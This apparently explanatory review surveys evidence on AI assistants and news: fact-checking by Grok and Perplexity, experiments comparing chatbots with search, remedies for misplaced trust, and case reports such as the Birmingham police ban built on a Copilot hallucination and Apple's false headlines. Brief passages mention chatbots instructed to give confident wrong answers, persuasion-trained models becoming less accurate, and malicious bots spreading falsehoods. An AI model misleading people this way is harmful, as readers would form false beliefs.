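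Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a higher share, 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in the spring of 2025. They included every language and used a language model to judge the purpose of each request, so the two shares aren't comparable. A further 36.6% of requests were for other information, such as who was in a picture. Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges and war in 9.5%.

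Professional fact-checkers hired for *@Grok Is This True?* also rated 100 of the posts, and the paper compares the two bots with each other on all the posts that both rated.

| Comparison | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Grok and the fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and the fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| The fact-checkers and one another | 64.0% |
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |

The fact-checkers disagreed with one another on more than a third of the posts, and many disagreements must have been about degree, so it doesn't follow that Grok was wrong 45% of the time. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that the two bots contradicted each other outright, with one rating a claim true and the other rating it false, on 13.6% of the posts they both rated. In a later version of the study, which used 188 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another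 59.3% of the time, so Grok did almost as well as a second fact-checker would have.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those that used phrases such as "is this true". About 15% of the questioned posts were about war and geopolitics, and another 15% were about politics and government. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true.

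If people doubt true posts about as often as false ones, an assistant that rejected every claim would mislead about half of the people who asked. However, the evidence for this even split relies on Grok's verdicts about what was true. Wack and Warren checked a sample of 600 requests with Perplexity. Excluding claims Perplexity couldn't resolve, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This makes the even split more credible, though two models that search the same web can make the same mistake.

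Only 30% of Grok's replies named or linked to a source. Most of the rest referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, so anyone who wanted to check the verdict had to find sources themselves. But the alternative on X was often no correction at all, because Community Notes, which X users write and rate, appeared on just 3.3% of the questioned posts. Half of those notes arrived more than seven hours after the first request to Grok, which typically replied within about a minute.

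Wack and Warren did not observe whether people accepted Grok's verdicts. Some users did not want a verdict when they tagged Grok, since tagging it under a rival's post can be a way to mock the post. A language model classed 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

### Which outlets assistants cite

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, recorded which publishers four AI tools cited when answering questions about the news. ChatGPT cited *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Independent* most often, according to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that *The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The BBC, Britain's most widely used news source, appeared in no answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but in 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews.

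IPPR attributes these differences to a mix of licences, blocks and unclear rules. *The Guardian* has licensed its journalism to AI companies, while the BBC has tried to keep them out. ChatGPT appears to comply with the BBC's wishes, according to Digital Journal. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) notes that Perplexity cited the BBC widely even though the broadcaster blocks its crawlers.

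The effect of blocking is clearer here than the effect of licensing. ChatGPT never cited the BBC, Britain's biggest news source, and there is no obvious explanation other than blocking. *The Guardian* is large and free to read online, so it might have been cited often even without a licence. The difference between Google's two products may also reflect how much control publishers have over each. Agarwal and Sen note that British competition authorities have proposed letting publishers opt out of AI summaries, which suggests that the BBC had no easy way of doing so.

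Tobitt reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single news brand, which raises the risk of correlated errors. Still, relying on a few professional outlets is safer than relying on a wider range of sources that includes the angry blog from Velmouth. Assistants can also answer correctly without citing a particular outlet. Systems that hardly ever cited the BBC did well on questions drawn from its stories. IPPR (2026) warns that an assistant's choice of sources can change overnight, so the pattern may not last.

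Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compares publishers' traffic before and after they blocked crawlers. Among the 50 largest publishers, blocking was associated with a fall in traffic of about 7%, although the margin of error just includes zero. Among those ranked 101st to 500th, there was no clear effect in either direction, so the *Courier* would learn little from the study about how blocking would affect its own traffic.

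## Experiments on what people believe and learn

In experiments, researchers can randomly assign people to use an assistant, use a search engine or get no help, and then test everyone on the same facts. This comes closer to showing what people believed after reading an answer and what they would have believed after reading something else, which browsing records don't show.

### An assistant compared with a search engine

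The most direct test took place in Britain. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people to research political topics and randomly assigned each person to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an internet search engine. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and one worked at Anthropic.

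Participants first rated how far they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Half of the statements were true. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings shift just because people answer the same questions twice.

Doing research increased participants' belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones. The combined gain was 0.26 in the units of the statistical model, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.32. The gain was 0.02 larger for chatbot users than for search users, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

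The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found that people who asked a chatbot ended up knowing more than before, and that their gain was similar to that of people who used a search engine. This counts against the fear that fluent falsehoods leave chatbot users knowing less. The experiment used models from 2024, most of which could not search the web. Unlike the audits, it also measured how well people do with the source that the assistant replaces. The paper concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated.

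The paper's title claims more than the data can support. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they cite their interval's coverage of this whole range as evidence of equality. But showing that two methods are equally good requires an interval that fits inside the range, and theirs is more than twice as wide. If the average gain was 0.26, the chatbot's gain could have been anywhere from about 30% smaller than the search engine's to about two-thirds larger. The data do rule out that chatbot users learned nothing.

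The test could also detect false beliefs only about the 16 statements. If a chatbot invented a quotation from a minister, a participant may have believed it without any question revealing this, and the same is true of anything false that the search users read. The topics were long-running debates covered by thousands of documents, where language models should do best. Nobody had to ask about recent events, such as last night's council meeting, so the result is much better evidence about political background knowledge than about hallucinated news.

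Two American studies had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help in two nationally representative experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantively more than Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that answered from the official voter guide to California's referendums of November 2024, and compared it with a digital version of the guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. BallotBot already had the right document, so it skipped the retrieval step, where most of the errors began in the test by Suzgun and colleagues.

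In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. However, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Their study involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). A company that trained an assistant to win arguments could therefore increase both the number of wrong answers it gives and the share of them that people believe.

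### When the answer is wrong

Even if people learn more on average, the few who receive a false answer may be seriously harmed. To measure that harm, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so some insert the errors themselves.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people across three experiments. The participants solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others.

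In the first experiment, people with access to a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts accuracy with faulty advice at roughly 31%, which implies about 46% for people working alone. Bad advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about a third. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of the chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender".

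By the same figures, consulting an assistant that is right with probability p changes accuracy by an average of 25p − 15(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would add 23 points. This is a comparison with having no help, though, and a person with a question about the news could read a newspaper instead. Anyone can also check an answer about the bat and the ball by adding up the prices, but a resident can't work out how the council voted by reasoning alone.

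In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines, half of them true. They asked participants either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would share it. Some participants saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, some saw a fact check written by people, and some saw only the headline.

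ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed three, called four false and expressed uncertainty about 13. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Overall, its verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The estimated effect was a 4.5-point loss, with an interval from a 10-point loss to a gain of just under one point. Fact checks by people produced an 18-point gain, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

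Another group could click to see ChatGPT's verdict or leave it hidden. About half of these participants opened nearly all of the verdicts, 37 out of 40 on average, and the rest opened seven or eight. If people differ this much in everyday life, an average rate of checking describes few of them.

ChatGPT 3.5 could not look anything up, so it had little chance of confirming recent news. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.1 with web search. One was told to adopt a left-leaning outlook and restricted to outlets such as *The Guardian*. The other was told to lean right and restricted to outlets such as Fox News. The two versions correctly labelled 85 to 91% of false headlines and 80 to 91% of true ones, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 correctly labelled 15% of true ones. In the experiment, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines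 on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated their trust again.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study (412 people) | Change in trust, second study (293 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
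| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot judged a true headline, a wrong verdict did about as much harm as a right one did good. So, excluding headlines it called unverifiable, the chatbot would need to be right about true headlines just over half the time to do more good than harm. For false headlines the threshold is lower, about 37% in the first study. Both versions were well above these thresholds.

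The chatbot's political slant made little difference. People's trust in a headline moved toward the chatbot's verdict even when its slant opposed their own politics, although such a chatbot was slightly less persuasive about true headlines that their own side would dislike. One reason for the small effect may be that both versions had to cite fact-checking sites where possible, which would have kept their verdicts similar. Slant mattered more when people could choose a chatbot. In the second study, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

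The study by He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from thinking about a headline for longer. The wrong verdicts also weren't random, and presumably fell on the harder headlines, where people may have been easier to sway. Neither problem explains why trust in true headlines rose by about a point after one verdict and fell by about as much after the other.

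People can also pick up beliefs from an assistant they never consulted. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, had 1,265 people rate political statements on a five-point scale and then read three responses. One group read only responses from other participants, while the other read two from participants and one from a bot that the researchers had given the correct answers and that tailored its argument to the reader. Beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth in the bot group and 0.10 in the other. (One table swaps the two figures, evidently by mistake.) About 70% of people in the bot group chose to follow the bot at least once. The researchers warn that a malicious bot could probably spread falsehoods in the same way.

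### A week later

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit of a correction lasts. They showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. For example, the caption on a picture of a 2020 parade in Ohio claimed that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. A control group got no correction. The others got links to sources, a written explanation, or a chatbot that questioned them about the picture in five steps before giving its verdict.

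The immediate gains were small. In Jaidka and colleagues' analysis of about 2,200 people, the chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary), the written explanation by 0.04 and the links by 0.02. Only the chatbot's effect was statistically significant, but the 0.06 gap between the chatbot and the written explanation could easily be due to chance. All three corrections made people less willing to share false claims by about the same amount (0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations).

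After a week without help, the chatbot's advantage had disappeared. Compared with the control group, its users' scores had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.09), while the groups given links and written explanations had hardly changed. Jaidka and colleagues argue that this is a real decline specific to the chatbot, and suggest that people trusted its verdicts without learning how to reach them. Since the immediate gain was about 0.07 points, a fall of 0.10 would put chatbot users roughly level with people who had received no correction. It is believable that the gain faded, but the evidence that a chatbot leaves people worse off than no correction is much weaker. That evidence comes mainly from a few subgroups in India and Singapore, and the American data show no consistent decline.

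This test was also demanding because the follow-up included claims that people had not discussed with the chatbot. It therefore partly measured whether one session had taught them a general skill, whereas someone who learns from an assistant that the Eastgate Bridge will close for eighteen months only has to remember that fact.

Jaidka and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, 894 people in the United States and India received political information from either a chatbot or a plain list with the same content. The chatbot group felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but did worse at spotting misinformation. In the other, by Rani and colleagues, 67 people completed a month of AI-assisted news checking. They were more accurate while they had the assistant, but four weeks after losing it they did worse than at the start. The sample was small, so this result only justifies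 a larger study.

### Which remedies make people more careful?

A good remedy makes people doubt wrong answers without making them doubt right ones, but most experiments measure only whether people become more or less trusting overall.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several features that a company could add to an AI summary. In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same wording for each answer, but some saw it with links and others with coloured highlights. Orange highlights marked claims that other pages contradicted or did not support. Participants rated the answers on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings to measure trust.

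In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a model instructed to change their political views. Some participants first read a short warning that such models can make mistakes, present information selectively and try to persuade.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Did people distinguish right answers from wrong ones? |
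| --- | --- | --- |
| Links to sources (Li and Aral) | Trust rose by 0.09 points out of 7 | No sign of it: bad links raised trust about as much as good ones |
| Highlighting doubtful claims (Li and Aral) | Trust fell by 0.16 points out of 7 | Unknown, because people rated whole answers |
| An "unsure" verdict (DeVerna and colleagues) | Belief in false headlines rose by 9 percentage points | No: it helped the false headlines |
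| A warning before the conversation (Orchinik and Rand) | The model changed people's views by 48% less | Not tested |
| Payment for accuracy with instant feedback (Shaw and Nave) | People rejected wrong advice more often | Partly, though wrong advice still lowered accuracy |

Links did the least to make people careful. For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Participants trusted these versions only 0.02 points less, which could be chance. They spent about six seconds longer on each question when the answer had links, but there is no sign they used the time to catch the bad ones. With only one bad link per answer, some people will have clicked on a good one instead.

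One of Google's original answers, about government policy to fight inflation, was wrong. It included measures for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and linked to an article about deflation. Inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly increased trust. A reader who took the link as a sign of quality would have been more likely to believe the wrong answer.

Li and Aral also report that people trust AI answers less than the same text presented as an ordinary search result. The difference was only 0.04 points, and it was not significant when the researchers checked it by reshuffling the groups at random (p = 0.27). A better reading is that people trusted the two about equally.

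The effect of expressing doubt seems to depend on how the assistant does it. Orange highlights lowered trust, especially when there were no green ones to mark well-supported claims. But when ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about a false headline, more people believed it. Its replies often opened with words like "It is possible that" before admitting that it had no information, and a reader might take this as mild support. ChatGPT was unsure about only two of the false headlines, so the 9-point rise may reflect those two more than doubt in general. In the later study by He and colleagues, each reply began with a plain verdict, and "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments. It also lowered trust in true headlines in the first experiment but raised it slightly in the second.

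The warning had the largest relative effect, although the absolute effect was about two points on a 100-point scale. It had no significant effect on people's trust in AI in general. But Orchinik and Rand tested political attitudes, and they point out that factual beliefs may respond differently. Suppose the warning also halved people's belief in factual answers, right and wrong alike. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100 and people would otherwise believe everything, the warning would prevent two or three false beliefs and 47 or 48 true ones. The same warning would be well worth giving about an assistant that someone has set up to mislead people.

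Payment and feedback come closest to a good remedy, because people had a reason to think about each answer and learned at once when they were wrong. Wharton Executive Education reports that, with both, people became far more likely to override wrong advice. News readers get no such feedback and may never learn that an answer about a distant election was wrong.

None of these experiments tested the common advice to ask a second assistant or run a second search. Following this advice would probably catch some mistakes. Grok and Perplexity sometimes contradicted each other about the same post, and a person who saw both replies would know that one was wrong. It would help less with a false claim on a web page that both assistants find.

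### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments gave people one short session with an assistant, but trust in real assistants can build up over months. Of these studies, only the one with 67 people followed regular use for as long as a month.

The researchers also chose the topics and often the exact questions. When people choose their own questions, they ask about what they already half believe, and may build a mistake into the question. Even in an experiment, participants influence what they are told. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of being assigned to it, not the effect of what it wrote. For example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll in the same group would have very different conversations. By the same reasoning, if people who received a hallucination ended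 up less informed than people who didn't, the cause might be the hallucination or the kind of question they tend to ask.

The error rates also differed from those of real assistants. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, while the bot in the social network experiment always had the truth. The best assistants were wrong much less than half the time on the BBC questions. If people check less when errors are rare, each error could mislead a larger share of readers than it did in the laboratory. Taking part in a study also affects how people behave. Li and Aral told participants that they might see fictitious information, which probably made them more suspicious than usual, but they also had little to lose by being wrong.

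A better experiment would randomly give people an assistant or take one away for several months, let them ask whatever they liked, and quiz them regularly on recent events. Agarwal and Sen have already used part of this method, with a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries from some users at random. Their study counted clicks, but adding a weekly news quiz would have shown whether the summaries left users better or worse informed.

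## Case reports: how a false answer reaches other people

In most of the experiments, a false answer went no further than the person who read it. Outside the laboratory, people copy answers into emails, reports and articles, and the next reader often can't tell that an assistant wrote them. The best-documented case comes from Birmingham, England, where police cited a nonexistent football match to argue for keeping an Israeli club's fans out of a stadium.

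### The match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv at home on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police expected protests and disorder, and advised the city's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of police, council and others that discusses safety at events. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets.

Six weeks earlier, an intelligence manager at the force had asked Microsoft Copilot when Maccabi last played in the UK. The answer was a match against West Ham United, a London club, in November 2023. In a letter to MPs, Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, traced what happened to that answer inside the force. The table adds later events from the official inspection and parliamentary evidence.

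| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5 September 2025 | The intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the results to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics. |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager mentions the match at the operation's first strategy meeting. It also appears in the silver commander's plan. |
| 16 October | The advisory group bars the away fans after a police briefing that does not mention the match. |
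| 24 October | The group reconsiders, with a written police report that does mention the match. The ban stands. |
| 1 December | Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, tells MPs that the match never happened. The chief constable blames "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search. |
| 6 January 2026 | The chief constable tells MPs that the match came from a Google search and that the force does not use AI. |
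| 9 January | The chief constable learns about the Copilot search, and corrects his evidence three days later. |

The false answer was close to the truth. According to Mann, in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), West Ham did play on the date in question, but they beat Olympiacos of Greece 1–0. He thought Maccabi were playing a Ukrainian team. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that someone at the force called the error "an AI hallucination". That is probably right, but we can't rule out that Copilot copied the mistake from a page it retrieved, because we don't have a list of those pages.

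As the answer moved from an email to a plan and then to an official report, its origin became unclear. The chief constable gave MPs two wrong explanations before the right one. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he did not intentionally mislead them. The use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised, and staff did not tell him about it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

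Mann pointed out that if Maccabi had played in London two years earlier, the obvious next step was to ask the Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved. Nobody made that phone call, which would have exposed the error. A correct answer would also have been useful, because Maccabi's last match in the UK was against Chelsea, with about 3,000 Maccabi fans present, and the force could have asked for the police report on it.

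The force had an intelligence unit to validate material like this, but Cooke found that parts of the written report had bypassed it. In a Commons debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a committee member called it extraordinary that nobody had cross-checked the information, "whether from AI or elsewhere".

### Did Copilot cause the ban?

The invented match probably had little effect on the decision. The police told the advisory group about it only after the group had barred the fans, and having played an earlier match would not count against them. It may have influenced the decision indirectly, because Cooke notes that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. The group also treated the later report as the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and could have changed its mind.

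Other information from Copilot may have mattered more. The force changed its plans largely because of disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about that disorder also came from a Copilot query. Some of these claims were in a letter that the officer in overall command sent to the advisory group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. So false information from an assistant did reach the group in time to influence it.

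The letter stated, for example, that "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, and that pro-Palestinian protesters had apparently thrown him in. The committee does not say which of the letter's claims came from Copilot, so this one may have had a human source.

People certainly made some of the other mistakes. The written report gave the number of police officers on the streets of Amsterdam as 5,000, while the Dutch police gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200. The chief constable said the 5,000 was a "professional assumption" by the silver commander. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police had also thrown away his handwritten notes of the meeting. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment of the Maccabi fans. Without Copilot, the force would probably still have exaggerated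 the danger they posed, but without citing a football match that never took place.

The match went ahead without the fans 25 days before Mann gave evidence, so the correction came too late for them. The chief constable has since stepped down, according to Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*. In August, the police watchdog announced that it was investigating his conduct, along with three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). The watchdog alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

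The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In their full report, published in September 2026, the inspectors recommend that members of advisory groups declare any use of AI tools and that a person always verify the output. The declaration is more useful here, because an officer who had seen "source: Copilot" beside the West Ham match would have had a reason to look it up.

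### False headlines under the BBC's name

In December 2024, iPhone owners could receive a false headline without asking a question. Apple had introduced a feature that combined several notifications from the same app into one short summary. The BBC had sent alerts about Luigi Mangione, whom police had just arrested over the killing of an American health insurance executive. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* reports that the summary began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", which he had not done. Items about Syria and South Korea followed in the same line, so the summary looked like an ordinary round-up.

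The BBC complained, but there were more mistakes. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists false alerts, including one announcing that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before the match took place and another claiming that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

*BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) describes how Apple's summary feature shortened a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". The system had the right source but changed its meaning while shortening it. Misreading the right page was a rare cause of error in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, but those systems were much larger than Apple's. Willison understands that Apple's summaries came from a model with 3 billion parameters running on the phone itself.

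These summaries combined a hallucination with a misattribution, and the misattribution probably did more to make people believe them. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the alerts seemed to come from inside the news organisations' own apps. A reader who would have doubted a chatbot therefore had reason to believe the headline if they trusted the BBC. If each phone generated its own summaries, the BBC also could not see them and depended on readers to report the bad ones.

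Apple responded in January 2025. Its iOS 18.3 update turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps, put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning about errors, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that the news summaries later returned.

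People now choose whether to turn on notification summaries for news apps. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a red warning on the set-up screen that reads "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Readers can check a summary by tapping it to see the original alerts. But someone who glances at a locked phone and sees a believable headline has little reason to tap it, and may have read the warning months earlier.

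### Grok and pictures of breaking news

Grok's replies on X are public, so a wrong answer to one person can mislead everyone who reads the thread. Pictures of breaking news are a particular problem because people want to know at once whether they are real. Full Fact reports that Grok misidentified a Metropolitan Police video of a crowd at a London rally as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. Anyone who believed Grok would have wrongly concluded that the police were passing off old footage as new.

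Some of the mistakes in Full Fact's 2026 trial would have been hard to catch. In March, arsonists attacked ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity in Golders Green, London. When Full Fact asked Grok about an AI-generated image of the burning ambulances, Grok answered that it showed the real scene. A reader who searched for the attack to check this would have found plenty of reliable reports of it, and might have taken them as proof that the image was genuine. Grok corrected its answer after Full Fact published a fact check.

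In other cases, a fake image was already spreading and the assistant called it real. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted as genuine an AI-generated image that the British politician Lee Anderson had shared, so a follower who doubted it would not have learned it was fake by asking both.

The answers in the trial went only to Full Fact's reporters, so they show what the models generate but not that anyone passed it on. Some of the answers also support OpenAI's objection that the models got links instead of pictures. When asked about a fake image of a political rally in Wigan, ChatGPT identified it as "the East Lancs car boot sale" and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "the back of a bus". If the models couldn't open the link, their answers should have included that, since a user who pastes a link into an app may not know it wasn't opened.

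### Which cases come to light

The Birmingham case shows that an assistant's false answer can end up in an official report, but nobody knows how many police reports contain text from an assistant or how many of those contain errors.

The false West Ham match was discovered because of the row over the ban. The prime minister publicly called the ban wrong, MPs held hearings, and the inspectors reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Even so, the chief constable did not learn of the Copilot search until four months after it was made. A false detail in the plan for an ordinary Saturday match would not get this much attention.

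The error was also unusually easy to prove, because fixture lists are public. It is much harder to show that an assistant exaggerated how organised some disorder was, which may be why the invented match became famous while the Copilot claims about Amsterdam did not.

Reporters also prefer to cover dramatic errors, such as a false headline about a suicide, over minor ones, such as a wrong date for a bridge's reopening. Published cases therefore probably leave out most minor errors and make the typical error look more serious than it is.

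News coverage can also exaggerate the AI's role. The headline of PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* describes the ban as a decision that "was based on AI making stuff up", but in the letter the article quotes, the chief constable admitted only that the West Ham match came from Copilot. Hello Rayo's wording, that the hallucination "helped police justify the move", is closer to the official record. Even the IOPC describes the 24 October report as having "underpinned" the ban, although the group had first imposed it eight days earlier.

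### AI-written newspaper articles

A newspaper article can spread an assistant's mistake to far more people than a police report can. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It classified 5.2% as AI-generated and another 4.0% as a mixture of AI and human writing.

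The researchers used Pangram, a program that estimates from the text whether AI wrote it, because they could not ask 34,608 authors how they had written their articles. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. The program seems to mistake human writing for AI only rarely. It flagged 5 of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 articles, far fewer than the 17,059 it flagged.

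Russell and colleagues also ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of the "AI" labels. At these rates, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of the whole collection. The overall estimate therefore looks sound, but the label on any one article is much less certain. A detector also can't show what a journalist used AI for. A "mixed" article might contain a paragraph that a model invented, or a reporter's own notes that a model tidied up.

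Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. The rate was 28% for weather reports and about 4% for stories on war and conflict. Readers seldom know that AI was used. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven writers disclosed it.

To compare accuracy, the researchers manually checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. With samples this small, the true rates could be about 32 to 51% for AI-generated articles and 2 to 11% for human-written ones, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

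AI may account for only part of the gap. AI-generated articles came more often from small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind. The researchers also counted any fluent but factually incorrect statement as a hallucination, so the five human-written articles may contain only ordinary errors.

If the samples are typical, we can work out how many articles with such a claim each group contributes.

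| Pangram's label | Articles per 1,000 | Share with a hallucinated claim | Articles with one, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | 909 | 5% | 45 |
| AI-generated | 52 | 41% | 21 |
| Mixed | 40 | Not checked | Unknown |

There are thus about twice as many flawed human-written articles as flawed AI-generated ones, because far more articles are written by humans. But AI-generated articles make up only a twentieth of all articles and at least a fifth of the flawed ones, even if every mixed article contains an error. If newspapers used AI for half of their articles without checking them any better, the number of flawed articles would more than triple.

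AI text can also get into an article that a person wrote. Russell and colleagues describe a story in a Californian newspaper, the *Calexico Chronicle*, that Pangram classed as human-written. It contained a quotation about a grant for planting trees at schools. AI had apparently written the quotation, and someone had probably supplied it to the reporter. The quotation may be accurate, but a reporter who copies a false AI-written statement from a press release gives it the newspaper's authority without using an assistant.

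### From the newspaper back to the assistant

Suppose the *Velmouth Courier* has lost most of its staff, and its editor asks a model to turn notes on the council meeting into an article. The notes give no reason for closing the bridge, so the model invents a lorry crash to explain it. The next day, a resident asks an assistant why the bridge is shut. The assistant finds the *Courier*'s article and answers that there was a crash, with a link to the article.

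The crash story began as a hallucination and has become a repeated falsehood. The resident who follows the link will find the same story in the newspaper. So will a researcher who checks answers against the pages they cite, as Xu and colleagues did for Google's summaries.

There is evidence for separate parts of this loop. Russell and colleagues show that newspapers publish AI-generated articles containing false claims. Full Fact found in a trial that an assistant can use made-up articles as sources. When its reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Full Fact doesn't say whether AI wrote those articles. Assistants also cite propaganda sites,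 which is similar evidence, except that the owners of those sites publish falsehoods on purpose.

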